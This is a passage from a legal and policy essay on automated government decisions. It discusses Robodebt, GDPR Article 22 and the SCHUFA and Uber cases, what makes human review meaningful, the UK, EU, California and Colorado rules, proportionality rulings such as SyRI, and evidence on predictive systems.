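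The duty is not very strict. In a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into, and that a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once officials rely heavily on a tool, they need information about it to decide rationally. That may be optimistic, since a court that defers to an authority's view of what it needed to know may also accept that a vendor's brochure was enough. But some authorities might fail even a lenient test. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of adequate assessment of how the UK's asylum tools affect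 the quality of decisions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the program treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

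Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The program spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to owe A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in all, even though she owes nothing.

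Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked with employers as well. The new scheme left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the department could raise the debt from the average alone. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not say that the law would have to change. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier rulings, and the government did not appeal them to the second tier, which publishes its decisions. The department cancelled or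 recalculated the debts in those cases and continued to pursue everyone else's.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, who had received a demand for about A$2,750, sued in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, because an average could not establish that she owed anything. It later promised to refund about A$720 million. When Justice Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

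The debts were unlawful because Australian law did not allow anyone, human or computer, to replace actual earnings with an average. Automation was not the cause, since the law already allowed computers to make many benefit decisions, and a caseworker who did the same sum by hand would have had no more authority than the program. The system largely did what the department told it to do, which was to raise debts, but the department had no authority to give that instruction. Comparing the system's influence with its instructions, or testing how accurately the program followed them, would have missed this problem.

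### A crisis of legitimacy, or a job for existing law?

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron see cases of failed automation as signs of a general crisis. They start from the premise that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and work efficiently. An agency that runs software its own staff do not understand weakens its claim to expertise, and frequent errors weaken its claim to efficiency.

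Stone and Mittelstadt object that Calo and Citron's argument turns a question about entitlement into one about competence. If the agency hired better engineers and fixed the errors, Calo and Citron's complaint would no longer apply, but the vendor might still hold a power that nobody gave it. The objection is philosophically fair, but the argument is still useful to a legislature. A legislature that delegated a power because of an agency's expertise has good reason to take the power back if that expertise is gone.

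The legal scholar Cary Coglianese is more relaxed. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argue that American agencies can use machine learning within existing legal doctrine. The US Constitution lets Congress delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and a program needs its goal stated more exactly than officials usually do. Due process requires courts to weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the burden on government, and an accurate system could do well on that test. Coglianese thinks more than legality matters, and wants people to still be able to deal with a human being who listens.

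British opinion is also divided. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has examined where judicial review is suited to automated decisions and where it is not yet. In another speech, he was cautiously optimistic that the courts could adapt. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused". It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the bodies that use their systems, even though those bodies are often less able to find and prevent the harm.

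Robodebt gives both sides some support. Coglianese could point out that the courts needed no new law about AI, since an ordinary rule about proving a debt was enough. Calo and Citron could reply that this rule existed from the start and the government's own lawyers had explained it, yet the department kept sending demands for four years. Existing doctrine seems adequate for identifying what was wrong with a scheme like this, but it did much less to stop Robodebt, because a court could rule only after someone with a small debt was willing to sue the government.

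## When does the law treat the system as the one deciding?

Robodebt would have been unlawful even if people had done all the sums by hand. But some laws apply only when an automated system has enough influence over a decision about a person. Some of these cover a system only if it effectively decides alone, while others cover any system that makes a real difference to the outcome. In some places, a decision covered by these laws is unlawful unless an exception applies; in others, the organisation may go ahead but must tell the person and offer a human review.

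### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, so suspending a payment almost certainly qualifies.

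An organisation may let a system decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A legislature could therefore authorise the benefits office to suspend payments automatically, as long as the law also protected claimants' rights.

Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", to take a decision outside Article 22. The regulators rejected the literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any decision in which a human took part. If a caseworker approves every flag without looking at the file, Article 22 still covers the suspension. The guidelines also treat the article as a prohibition, so the office would break the law even if no claimant objected.

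Article 22, however, applies only when human judgment is missing, no matter how much influence the system has. If caseworkers review each file properly, their decisions are not solely automated, even if seeing the score changes 35 suspensions in 100.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would rewrite the article to list the conditions under which organisations may use solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

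National governments seem less keen on the change. The presidency of the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise text in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concludes that this text appears to drop the new structure for Article 22. In October 2026 Rijo still described the original wording as the law. The Commission's proposal would change when solely automated decisions are lawful, but it keeps the word "solely", so it would not change which decisions Article 22 covers.

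### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused someone a loan, and that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since lenders decided whom to lend to. If the courts had accepted this, only the lender would have owed the person an explanation, and it might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

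In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another body "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

Under the ruling, influence over a decision matters more than who formally makes it. If the fraud-score vendor calculates the scores itself, it can't defend itself just by saying that caseworkers sign the letters. But the ruling concerned contracts and two separate organisations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a public benefit, or to a score that an office calculates for its own staff.

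The court also did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. The finding about refusals is similar to an agreement rate, which measures how often decisions match the score, but lenders might have refused many of the same people anyway because of their income or existing debts. A regulator applying the ruling would learn more by measuring how often a different score would have changed the lender's decision.

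### Uber's automatic deactivations

Uber received the largest fine so far for automated decisions, in a case about drivers who lost access to their accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

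The Board says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, dates them to 2020–2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

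The AP found that these decisions were fully automated and broke Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. In August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion in 2023.

Uber said it strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It also said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. The AP accepts that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling.

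The AP's decision covers temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. If it survives the appeal, the benefits office will find it hard to argue that a suspension is too temporary to count, since a claimant may need the money for rent next week. But the decision offers little guidance for offices where someone signs off on each case, because the AP found that nobody at Uber had made the deactivation decisions.

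### What makes a review meaningful

The AP published guidance in 2025 on what separates a real review from a symbolic one. It groups the factors under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. It warns that time pressure, poor knowledge of the technology and unclear screens can each affect the outcome, even when a reviewer is free to disagree.

The first heading covers the reviewers, who need enough knowledge to assess an output and the authority to depart from it. For example, a caseworker at the benefits office should know that the vendor trained the score on past suspensions, not on proven fraud. A policy that lets her override the score gives her little real authority if her supervisor treats every override as a mistake.

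Technology and design cover what she can see. If she sees only a red flag and a finished suspension letter, she has nothing to check the score against. To reach her own view, she needs the payslips, the claimant's explanation and some indication of what raised the score. A Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has a similar requirement: a reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations and the principal factors behind it.

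The review process includes when the reviewer gets involved and how much time she has. At the benefits office, a caseworker needs 4 minutes to agree with the system and 24 to override it. The office could make the review more meaningful by requiring a written reason for agreement too, or by giving caseworkers enough time for as many overrides as the files need. A review that happens only after the payment has stopped is too late to prevent missed rent, even if it corrects the mistake.

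Governance concerns who makes sure all this happens. Someone has to train the reviewers, watch their workload and check whether the review works in practice. The office could test the review by adding a few invented files with wrong flags and seeing whether caseworkers catch them. Without such a check, the director may believe the review is meaningful when it isn't.

Strength in one factor can't make up for a serious failure in another. A well-trained caseworker with full authority but no time can't review a file. The Colorado statute captures part of this in its condition that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". The AP's factors help explain why a reviewer might default to the output.

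### The United Kingdom's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but according to Rijo, Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

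The UK threshold is therefore worded more clearly than the EU's, because it puts into statute what European regulators had set out in guidance. But meeting it has lighter legal consequences. UK organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and these would affect a benefits office that scores disability claimants on their health records.

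Under Article 22D, ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to prevent sham reviews, for instance by ruling that approval without access to the file does not count. They could also declare a fairly thin review sufficient, and the safeguards would then not apply to decisions that the system had in practice made.

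### The AI Act's exemption for minor influence

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The requirements for listed systems are due to apply from December 2027.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from past decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A program that sorts claimants' documents by date would probably qualify.

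The fraud score would not qualify for the exemption, even if every caseworker ignored it, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. This rule avoids a difficult argument about how much influence the score has. The company that supplies a system assesses whether the exemption applies before putting the system on the market, when it can know what the system is for but not how tired caseworkers will use it. "Materially influencing" is therefore not a measurement of what happens in a particular office.

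### California and Colorado

California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces "human decisionmaking", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it along with any other relevant information, and has the power to change the decision based on that review (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

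Earlier drafts had a broader definition, and during the consultation some people objected that it could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that only assist human decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the narrower final wording to these concerns. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator.

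Colorado's law starts on the same day and has a much lower threshold. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, even if a human has the final say. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or constraining the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2026 to replace an earlier act on high-risk AI that had never taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

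The statute does not specify how large a factor has to be. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards in August. Standard 1 would exclude only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. Standard 2 would exclude any factor that is not substantial, which might include a score if other information played a significantly larger role.

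The two standards can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a file is ambiguous and the caseworker leans towards continuing payment, but a high score leads her to suspend it. Under Standard 1, the score clearly had more than a trivial impact. Under Standard 2, the office could argue that the rest of the file played the larger role, because she read all of it and it was consistent with suspension. Yet she would have continued payment if she had not seen the score.

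Both standards would also presume material influence when an output about a person matches the outcome and the decision-maker reviewed that output or received information the system had screened. The organisation could rebut this presumption with evidence. One kind of evidence listed under Standard 1 is an independent judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Researchers use this same first answer to calculate a switch fraction. Standard 2 relies more on whether the decision-maker examined other substantial information and had the authority and understanding to decide for herself.

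An interim draft in October adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomes that choice but wants to remove the presumption. He argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

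Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If the score changed only 2 of the benefits office's 95 suspensions, the presumption would still cover all 95. But a claimant can't see what the caseworker would have done without the score, while the office can keep records that show it. So it seems reasonable to require the office to produce this evidence, as long as a good first-answer record is enough to rebut the presumption. Without the current trigger, the state might have to prove influence from records that the office had little reason to keep.

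### One benefits office under six tests

Suppose the benefits office suspends 95 of the 100 flagged payments under each of two working conditions. In the rushed version, caseworkers see little except the flag, spend four minutes on each file and would have suspended 60 payments without the score. In the careful version, trained caseworkers read the evidence, have time to disagree and would have suspended 93 without the score. "Yes" in the last two columns means the system's influence crosses the legal threshold.

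| Test | Does the law cover this office? | Rushed review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: "solely" automated | Yes, if it is in the EU | Probably yes, because the review is a token | No |
| SCHUFA: another body "draws strongly" on the score | Unclear, since this is a benefit and not a contract | Probably yes, if the vendor calculates the score | Unclear, because nearly every flag still ends in suspension |
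| UK Article 22A: no meaningful human involvement | Yes, if it is in the UK | Probably yes | No |
| EU AI Act: exemption for no material influence | Yes, if it is in the EU | Yes, because the score profiles claimants | Yes, for the same reason |
| California: replaces or substantially replaces a human | No | Probably yes, if a covered business worked this way | No |
| Colorado: "materially influences" the decision | Probably not | Yes, by presumption | Presumed, but the office could probably rebut it |

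The rushed office would probably break EU law unless a statute authorised automatic suspensions. In the UK it could lawfully do the same if it offered the safeguards and did not use sensitive data. Its caseworkers would also fail California's test for human involvement, but this would make no difference to claimants because the California rules don't cover public benefits. The rules also generally apply to for-profit businesses, according to Wilson Elser, another law firm.

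Colorado's law does list public benefits. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a system that influences the reduction or termination of someone's energy subsidy. But the statute excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, and it applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a government office. A score that stops payments on suspicion of fraud could therefore fall outside the law, while a private contractor's score that stops them for ordinary ineligibility would be covered.

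None of the tests helps the 900 claimants whose files nobody opens much. Colorado comes closest, because its proposed presumption includes outputs that screen what reaches the decision-maker. But its right to human review arises only after an adverse outcome. If the office is underpaying a claimant and a low score keeps the file closed, the claimant has received no new decision to complain about.

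### The value of a signature

A common objection to thresholds such as "solely" is that an organisation can avoid the duties attached to them by hiring someone to click "approve". The National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement takes a tool outside California's definition, which spares them "burdensome compliance activities". This is a fair reading of the rules, but it gives companies a reason to look for the cheapest reviewer whose involvement would be sufficient.

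Defenders of these thresholds reply that regulators and courts look at actual practice, and an earlier Dutch case against Uber supports them. Several drivers sued after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber said a specialist team had made the decisions. A district court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. It had not explained, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

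The reply describes the law correctly, since every test that depends on human involvement requires more than a signature, but it gives less assurance about enforcement. A claimant can see the caseworker's name on the letter but not how long she spent on the file. The French drivers' complaints led to a fine about eight years after the earliest incidents. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and organisations will often get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a case. To judge actual practice, a regulator therefore needs records of review times, screens and first answers, and the Amsterdam ruling gives companies a good reason to keep them.

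Examining how reviews are done in practice also doesn't help when a review is genuine but the score still changes many decisions. Article 22, the UK rule and California's rules treat these as human decisions. Colorado's statute could treat them as decisions that the system materially influenced, which would be closer to the facts, although Standard 2 would still exclude some of these cases. But with a lower threshold, an office may have to send notices about tools that hardly matter, and claimants may stop reading the notices.

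Regulators can also check for token reviews without waiting for complaints. European data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. The GDPR's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as one of two examples of a significant automated decision. Recruiters who receive thousands of applications may open only those that a system recommends, so an inspector could start by asking an employer how many of the other applications a person has read.

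## Do the benefits and the safety record justify the authority given?

A system may hold its authority lawfully and still harm the people affected more than its benefits justify. Many courts examine this with a proportionality test. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) traces the test to Prussian courts of the late nineteenth century, which used it to limit arbitrary policing. The government must show that a measure has a proper aim, that it helps to achieve that aim (suitability), that no milder measure would work equally well (necessity), and that the gains justify the harm to the people affected (balance). A measure that fails any step fails the test. The test does not address whether the government was entitled to the power.

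### The four steps at the benefits office

Stopping payments to people who aren't entitled to them is a proper aim, and the office can support it with the statute and an estimate of its overpayments. Problems arise when the real aim is broader. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, Smuha writes, it asked bidders for a system that would reduce fraud and spending and also move people off welfare. A system built for that last purpose could look successful because it rejected people who qualified.

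To be suitable, a measure only has to make its aim more likely to be achieved. Showing this requires comparing flagged files with unflagged ones. Suppose investigators later confirm an overpayment in 80 of the 100 flagged files, while a random check finds grounds to suspend in 3 of 45 unflagged ones, or about 7%. The score would then easily meet the suitability test. But the office should get these figures from its own files. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) warns that the companies selling a technology often shape the case for its suitability. Its example is the UK Home Office, which relied on a test provider's voice recognition to identify cheating in English tests without examining the technology itself. The paper blames this for the mistaken deportation of thousands of people.

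To show that selecting files by score and suspending payments immediately are necessary, the office must compare each with a milder measure. It could open every file that lacks a recent payslip instead of using scores, and it could give claimants two weeks to send documents while payments continue. If the office has never tried sending a letter, it has little basis for claiming that letters don't work. However, the milder measure has to be equally effective, and a two-week delay would let some money go to people who aren't entitled to it. Under a strict reading of this requirement, almost any harsh measure that works slightly better than a milder one would pass the necessity test.

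Suppose each payment is $200 a week, and all five of the caseworkers' overrides are correct. The 95 suspensions then affect 80 overpaid claimants and 15 entitled ones, who wait six weeks for the office to correct the mistake. Compared with sending a letter first, immediate suspension saves two weeks of payments to each overpaid claimant, or $32,000 (80 × 2 × $200). It also withholds $18,000 from the entitled claimants (15 × 6 × $200), which the office later repays. Immediate suspension is better on money alone, but a family that goes six weeks without income may lose its home, and a refund won't get the home back. The office therefore needs evidence about what happened to people after a suspension, such as rent arrears and evictions, which its payment records won't contain.

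A policy that passes the test as a whole can still be disproportionate for one person. Smuha explains that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority read the law as "all or nothing". Parents who had acted in good faith had to repay the whole year's allowance if they could not document some of the childcare hours or their own contribution. Caseworkers need enough discretion to prevent results like this, even when a score correctly flags that something is missing.

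### The Dutch and German rulings

SyRI was a Dutch system that linked government records to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Its risk model gave people points for each warning sign. If a person's total passed a cut-off, officials checked for false positives, and the person could then become the subject of a risk report. The government could keep the report for two years and did not have to tell the person about it. Although a report could not be the only ground for a penalty, The Hague District Court (2020) held that it had a significant effect on the person's private life. The same reasoning could apply to the office's flags, since a flagged claimant is under suspicion before any caseworker has decided anything.

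The court accepted much of the government's case, including that there was a pressing need to act. Nobody disputed the government's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud. The civil society groups that had sued argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court answered that human rights law did not require the government to show beforehand that the system was effective. This is a very low standard for suitability, because a system could meet it without ever having detected fraud.

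SyRI failed the court's balancing test. The government kept the risk model secret, even from the court, so that people could not adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't verify that the warning signs were valid or tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. That link was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court found that the law provided no adequate way to check for discrimination, but did not find that SyRI discriminated. The law also did not require an independent review of each project before it began. The court did not object to risk profiles as such, and distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had compared limited data using objective criteria.

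OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* adds that the Dutch Parliament passed the SyRI law in 2014 without meaningful debate, and suggests that this may have persuaded the court to review the law so thoroughly.

The German case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically link and analyse their stored data to prevent serious crimes. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the laws had a legitimate purpose and were suitable. They were also necessary, because the analysis could produce leads that milder methods could not produce as well, but like SyRI they failed at the final step.

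The German court judged how serious the intrusion was partly by the methods police may use. An analysis is more intrusive if it reveals more about people, has a higher margin of error, is more likely to discriminate, or makes links that are harder to retrace. Police may use the most intrusive methods only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is an identifiable danger. If an analysis could reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, the ordinary limits on reusing data for new purposes may be enough.

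The two laws hardly limited the data or the methods. They would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person was. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, even though the Hesse police described a narrower practice and the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

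On this reasoning, formal authority needs justifying even when nobody uses all of it. Suppose the benefits office's score is a simple sum of ten items, but the contract lets the vendor switch to any model and any data. The office would have to justify the most intrusive system the contract allows. It could make this much easier, without changing any of the current flags, by listing the permitted data and methods in the contract.

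### Can a government keep the system's workings secret?

Warthon applies the proportionality test to secrecy about AI decisions, not to the use of AI. When a decision is fully automated, the GDPR gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. Governments sometimes withhold this information in the public interest, usually because people could use it to game the system or because answering requests would take too much work. Warthon argues that governments must prove such claims and then pass the rest of the test.

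Suppose the benefits office automates suspensions and refuses to tell a claimant why her score was high, because fraudsters might learn what to hide. This reason is plausible if the score depends on something she can easily misreport, but much weaker if it depends on her age. Even if the risk is real, the office could tell her which facts counted against her without revealing their weights, or let a trusted intermediary examine the model. If options like these would protect the system as well as a complete refusal, the refusal is unnecessary.

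Warthon draws several factors for the balance from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, including how sensitive the data are, how serious the restriction is, and what other protection the person has. In *Rijkeboer*, a man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data over the previous two years, but the city had deleted the records for the earlier year. The court accepted that keeping such records forever could be too great a burden, but it held that the city had not struck a fair balance, because it kept his basic data for much longer than its record of who had received them. An office that relies on a vendor may not know enough about the system to prove that secrecy is necessary.

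### Weighing things that have no common measure

Critics of the test object that its last step compares things with no common measure, such as $32,000 of public money and the risk that a family loses its home. Warthon cites Stavros Tsakyrakis, who argues that balancing lowers rights to the level of any other public interest, and Janneke Gerards, who points out that judges have no neutral way to measure intangible things. If these critics are right, the result may depend mainly on who the judge is.

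One reply is that courts can begin with a presumption in favour of the right, so that the two sides don't start with equal weight. Another, from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, is that the more a measure harms one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. This requires only ranking the two by seriousness, not measuring them in a shared unit. Most people would agree that losing a home is worse than the office overpaying someone by $400, although they couldn't say how many times worse.

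The reply works well when one side is clearly more serious, but it helps less in close cases. If a stricter threshold would spare three entitled claimants but miss eight overpayments, someone has to make a value judgment, as defenders of the test admit. But the test requires the office to state its judgment and give reasons, which makes the judgment easier to challenge. The earlier steps also settle some cases without any weighing. For example, a score is unsuitable if it finds no more overpayments than a random draw.

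Menéndez González and Syrrakos raise a different problem, which is that the test tends to focus on individuals and can miss harms that build up across a group. They mention that the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges*, a British case on police use of live facial recognition, has been criticized for overlooking collective harm. A monthly fraud score may barely affect any one claimant. But if people in a poor district come to believe that claiming benefits makes them suspects, some may stop applying. The office would notice this only if it compared applications before and after introducing the score.

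### Why an accurate prediction may not help anyone

A score can be accurate without making anyone better off, because the benefit also depends on how the office uses it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The fraud score only partly fits this definition, because it is meant to detect fraud that has already happened, but much of the criticism still applies.

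Some decisions need only a prediction. A good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such problems in their own analysis.

Even an accurate prediction may lead to a poor decision, for several reasons. People at equal risk may respond differently to help. Tutoring will not help a student who is leaving school because the family is moving to another city, but it might help one who is failing mathematics. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail itself makes reoffending more likely. And a prediction can draw attention away from better options. A court that predicts who will miss a hearing may detain those people when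 it could have helped them attend.

Past decisions can also distort the data. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as having a lower risk of readmission, because hospitals had been putting them in intensive care, where they did better. Relying on the model to decide who needed less care could have endangered them. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that in unemployment services, a prediction of high risk can fulfil itself. Poland's profiling tool could have had this effect and therefore looked accurate, since people in profile III got very little help and some may have stayed unemployed for that reason.

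Wang and colleagues chose eight prominent systems from 47 examples and found evidence of seven flaws in each, including the gap between prediction and decision. Some of this evidence is partial or circumstantial, and human decision-makers share several of the flaws. In their draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". They did not use that phrase in the thesis of the 2024 journal version, which is that the systems fail on their own terms. They propose that developers and the organisations using these systems should have to show that the systems work. This seems reasonable for a power as serious as stopping someone's income, and it would require more evidence than the Hague court did.

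### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its public schools predictions of how likely each middle-school student was to finish high school on time. The system rated each student as low, moderate or high risk, using more than 40 facts about them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 students and found that the system was good at ranking them by risk. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

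To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label, which was supposed to give students priority for help. They estimated that the label raised the on-time graduation rate by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). A 5-point gain would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

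The study can't show why the effect was so uncertain. Wisconsin advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave them no set instructions on how to act on the scores. No one systematically recorded what help the students received. If the warnings achieved little, either the predictions or the help could have been the cause.

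Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers could use only information about schools and districts, such as their size and budget, to find a group of students at least as suitable for help as the group the scores identified. This assumes that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. It also depends on Wisconsin's sharp divisions between rich and poor districts, so it may not hold in a place like New York City. Where it holds, a state could put extra teachers in the worst-off schools without predicting anything about individual children.

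### Compared with what?

The benefit of a system depends on the alternative it is compared with. The table gives invented monthly results for four ways the benefits office could spend the same money.

| Use of the money | Overpayments stopped or prevented | Entitled claimants who lose payments |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose files by instinct | 40 | 15 |
| Caseworkers open files without a recent payslip | 75 | 15 |
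| Caseworkers open files that the score flags | 80 | 15 |
| Advisers help claimants to report their income correctly | 70 | 2 |

The score stops twice as many overpayments as the caseworkers' instinct, which is the comparison a vendor would naturally choose. It stops only 5 more than the payslip rule. It stops 10 more than the advisers do, but wrongly cuts off 13 more people.

The fair baseline for an automated system is the best alternative the office could carry out for the same money. Current human decisions are a useful starting point, since they are what claimants will get if nothing changes, but improving on them means little if they are poor. A simple rule is often a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137 inputs. Such a rule is also easier for a claimant to understand and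 for a court to check.

The comparison should include spending the money on help whenever help could serve the same aim. Many overpayments probably come from honest mistakes, which advisers can prevent, but advice will not stop someone who is lying. If most of the losses came from organised fraud, the advisers' figure would be far below 70 and the case for the score would be stronger. The office would have to try the advisers in a few districts to find out.

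The comparison should also include the time that safeguards take. Wang and colleagues point out that explaining decisions and handling appeals properly uses up much of the time that automation is supposed to save. The caseworkers now spend about 8 hours a month on the flagged files. If a careful review took 24 minutes per file, they would need 40 hours. An office that promises claimants careful reviews can't also count the savings from quick ones as a benefit.

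### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence for AI-supported breast screening is much better than the evidence for the fraud score or the dropout warnings. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists. The AI estimated the risk of cancer in each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

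Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, without raising more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.
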